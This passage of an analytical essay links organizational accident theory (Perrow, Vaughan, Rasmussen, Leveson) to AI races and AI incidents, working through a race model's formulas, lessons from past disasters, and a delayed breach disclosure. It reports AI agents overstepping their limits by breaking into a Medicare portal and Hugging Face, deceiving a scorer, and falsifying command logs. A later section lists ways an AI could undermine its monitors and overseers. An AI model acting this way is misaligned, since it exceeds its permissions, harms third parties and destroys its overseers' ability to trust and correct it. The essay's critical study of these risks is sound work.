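A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, and whoever takes fewer precautions will probably win.

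Each team maximizes expected utility. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They then all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

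Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s − s(1 − e) = se more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/μ.

Loss: in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n.

The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(en)

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

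If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader always wins, and only its lead over the second team matters. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team has to drop to 0.3 to catch up, which gives it an expected utility of 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it 0.6 × (1 − 0.5), also 0.3, so it has no reason to try. If the leader were any safer, the second team would gain by undercutting it. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which makes close races more dangerous.

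For μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely, and so, more surprisingly, does more information. A team that does not know how strong it is has no reason to take more risks than the others. Once teams know their capabilities, weak ones take more risks to stay in the race, or a leader with a rival close behind drops its precautions.

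There are exceptions. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is lower when every team's capability is public (42%) than when each team knows only its own (56%). Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

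Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret makes trust harder to build.

### What one number leaves out

In the model, competitors can push a careful organization into danger, a possibility that Perrow and Vaughan mostly leave in the background. None of the teams is reckless or malicious. Each would prefer that all of them took full precautions, but a team that took them alone would risk losing to the others. Rasmussen described the same pressure to cut costs, and the model adds a formula for its strength.

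But a team in the model is a single player that knows its own safety level because it chose that level. At NASA, nobody chose the level, and managers' and engineers' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of a thousand. Suppose an AI company's leaders believe they have chosen a safety level of 0.9, but unreported problems have lowered it to 0.6. The chance of disaster if they win is then 40%, but they think it is 10% and see no reason to slow down.

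Nothing goes wrong in the model until the race is over, so the teams have no near misses to report or hide. This limits how far its result about information applies. In the model, the information that raises the risk is about which team is ahead. At Davis-Besse and Thiokol, people knew about faults in their own machines, and that knowledge would have reduced the risk if it had reached the right people or persuaded them. A company that took the model as a general argument for secrecy could suppress the reports it most needs.

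Armstrong and colleagues call their model simplified and suggest refinements, such as letting enmity differ between teams or letting the race unfold over time. All of these refinements still treat each team as a single rational player. It was natural for writers who had already described a superintelligence as a single rational player to describe a company the same way, and few of them had worked at an organization like NASA.

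### Old lessons for a new industry

In an article published in July 2026, Kroll and colleagues say they think people concerned with AI safety make a basic mistake in assuming that AI is "a completely novel or alien technology" for which safety has to be reinvented. They name Bostrom and Yudkowsky among those who assume this. They also reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when these distract from how harm arises in real systems. Their title refers to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and to the idea that a program can be unsafe in use whatever its area under the curve, a common score for how well it tells two kinds of case apart.

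They set out six lessons from earlier disasters that they think the AI industry has not learned:

| Lesson | Earlier cases | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations underestimate risk | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives override caution | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Constant rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Companies believe they are in an "AI race" |
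| Bad news does not travel upwards | Silicon Valley Bank | Findings about harm go through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and guard models |
| Blame falls on operators | Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, Air France 447 | Companies make the "human in the loop" responsible |

Silicon Valley Bank's case shows how an organization can find a danger and then lose sight of it. The bank's risk staff found in a test that higher interest rates would badly hurt its bonds, and then changed assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors fled.

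Kroll and colleagues distrust easy remedies such as appointing an official critic. This may achieve little, because experiments on teams have found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues know the dissent is only a role. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over decisions. Kroll and colleagues treat Challenger as the extreme case, since engineers objected to the launch but could not stop it.

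Kroll and colleagues' best example of an organization restraining itself comes from the software industry. Engineers who keep large websites running often work with an "error budget". If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for 0.1% of a 30-day month, or about 43 minutes. Once outages use up that time, new features have to wait. Senior managers can overrule this, but they have to justify it in a review afterwards. The system works because managers commit to it before they know which launch they will have to delay, and because outages cost the company money. Kroll and colleagues think that regulators have to apply the pressure when safety conflicts with a company's own interests.

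Their charge about novelty is only partly fair to the early theorists. Muehlhauser wanted AI to meet the standards for autopilots and much more, and Yudkowsky admired the habits of security engineers. But the charge holds for organizations, because the theorists explained why two companies might race but not why an engineer's memo might go unread at either one.

The rejection of risk "from AI" is harder to defend. Kroll and colleagues call surprising behaviour in a system that people do not fully understand "just a specific kind of surprise". That description fits a reactor valve that sticks, but an AI agent, unlike a valve, can look for a way around a repair. In the same month, OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face to find out how to deceive a scorer.

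### A component that acts on its controllers

A 2026 reply, by someone who had used Leveson's own diagrams to model loss of control for the British government's AI Security Institute, starts from those diagrams and accepts that safety is a property of whole systems. In a simple version, an AI agent is at the bottom. Above it are the staff and tools that train, deploy and monitor it, then the company's leaders, and at the top are regulators, courts, insurers and the public.

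In an ordinary plant, the process at the bottom can surprise its controllers but cannot set out to weaken them. An AI can in principle act back on every level that is supposed to control it, whether on someone's instructions or in pursuit of a wrong goal:

| Level | How an AI could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | It falsifies logs, or copies itself to a computer that keeps none |
| Research staff | It sabotages the work that would reveal its faults |
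| Company leaders | It misleads or manipulates them |
| Regulators and courts | It helps someone to lobby or litigate against oversight |
| The public | It spreads propaganda |

On this view, loss of control is usually gradual, because weakening one level of control makes the next easier to weaken. For example, a manager who is reassured by false logs may cut the monitoring staff. This resembles the drift toward accidents that Rasmussen described, except that an AI system inside the organization may be driving it.

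An AI could also remove a safeguard unintentionally, by doing people's jobs. Suppose each research staff member who sees a serious problem has an independent 2% chance of reporting it outside the company. If 100 see it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If AI takes over most of the research and only five people remain, the chance falls to about 10%. A small group is also easier to deceive or pressure.

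This reply answers Kroll and colleagues on the main point, because it uses the engineers' method to show what is unusual about AI. It is weaker evidence of how likely the danger is. Companies already lobby regulators and mislead the public without AI, as Boeing's dealings with its regulator showed. The argument has direct evidence at the lowest level, where some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to falsify the record of their commands, but it is still mostly a forecast for the upper levels.

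### Ninety-seven days

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Perrow, Vaughan and Rasmussen's work on organizational accidents is better suited than theories of ideal agents to studying how OpenAI and the government handled the breach.

Someone at OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked some of the safeguards on public models, to research spending on medicines. After failing to get unpublished data from one government body, the agent gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read some of the portal's program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles compared the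 data to something behind a low fence and was concerned that nobody had asked the agent to climb it.

Documents that a minister later released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes, show what happened next. The dates are Australian:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
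| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI apparently did not know for the first 54 days what its agent had done. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma, a security researcher, who concluded that other organizations should not expect to notice such behaviour either unless they monitor their agents as they run.

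OpenAI took another 29 days to write to the agency, and then used an address meant for tips from the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes for the breach and its response, and promises to help Australia work out how developers and governments should report such events. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

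The government was responsible for the last 14 days of the delay. The agency checked that inbox once a day. Its staff first saw a warning about a break-in by an AI on a Friday afternoon and began testing it on Monday.

The agent model explains the first event in the table quite well. An agent with a narrow goal met an obstacle and found a way round it. The model doesn't explain the other 97 days. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because investigators in any large organization prefer to report when they are sure. But the weakness stayed open while they waited, and an attacker could have found it too. Airlines and hospitals have rules about what to report, to whom and how soon, partly so that nobody has to decide this case by case.

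OpenAI had also been slow to disclose an earlier incident. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a large group of its agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, in events much like those at Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, in which unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. The company then said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour that appears in training and testing, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. That is true, but a company can tell a website's owner what its agents did there without an industry standard.

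### Who may talk to the evaluators

On 9 October 2026, three days after Kwon's appearance in Australia, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, called this a "breach of trust", and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job.

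Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what the policies allowed. A company has legitimate secrets, and a safety employee can mishandle them. But the effect on other staff does not depend on who is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed, some will talk to the evaluator less, and the evaluator will hear about fewer problems. In Vaughan's account, this would affect the next decision about whether to go ahead, but it would change nothing in the race model because the teams in that model have no employees.

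An outside audit could test whether warnings inside a company reach anyone who can act on them. Researchers, developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 reported that such audits were still uncommon in AI. They also thought better use of existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. An auditor who visited OpenAI that month could have asked who was responsible for telling a foreign government about a breach, and how long that person could wait.
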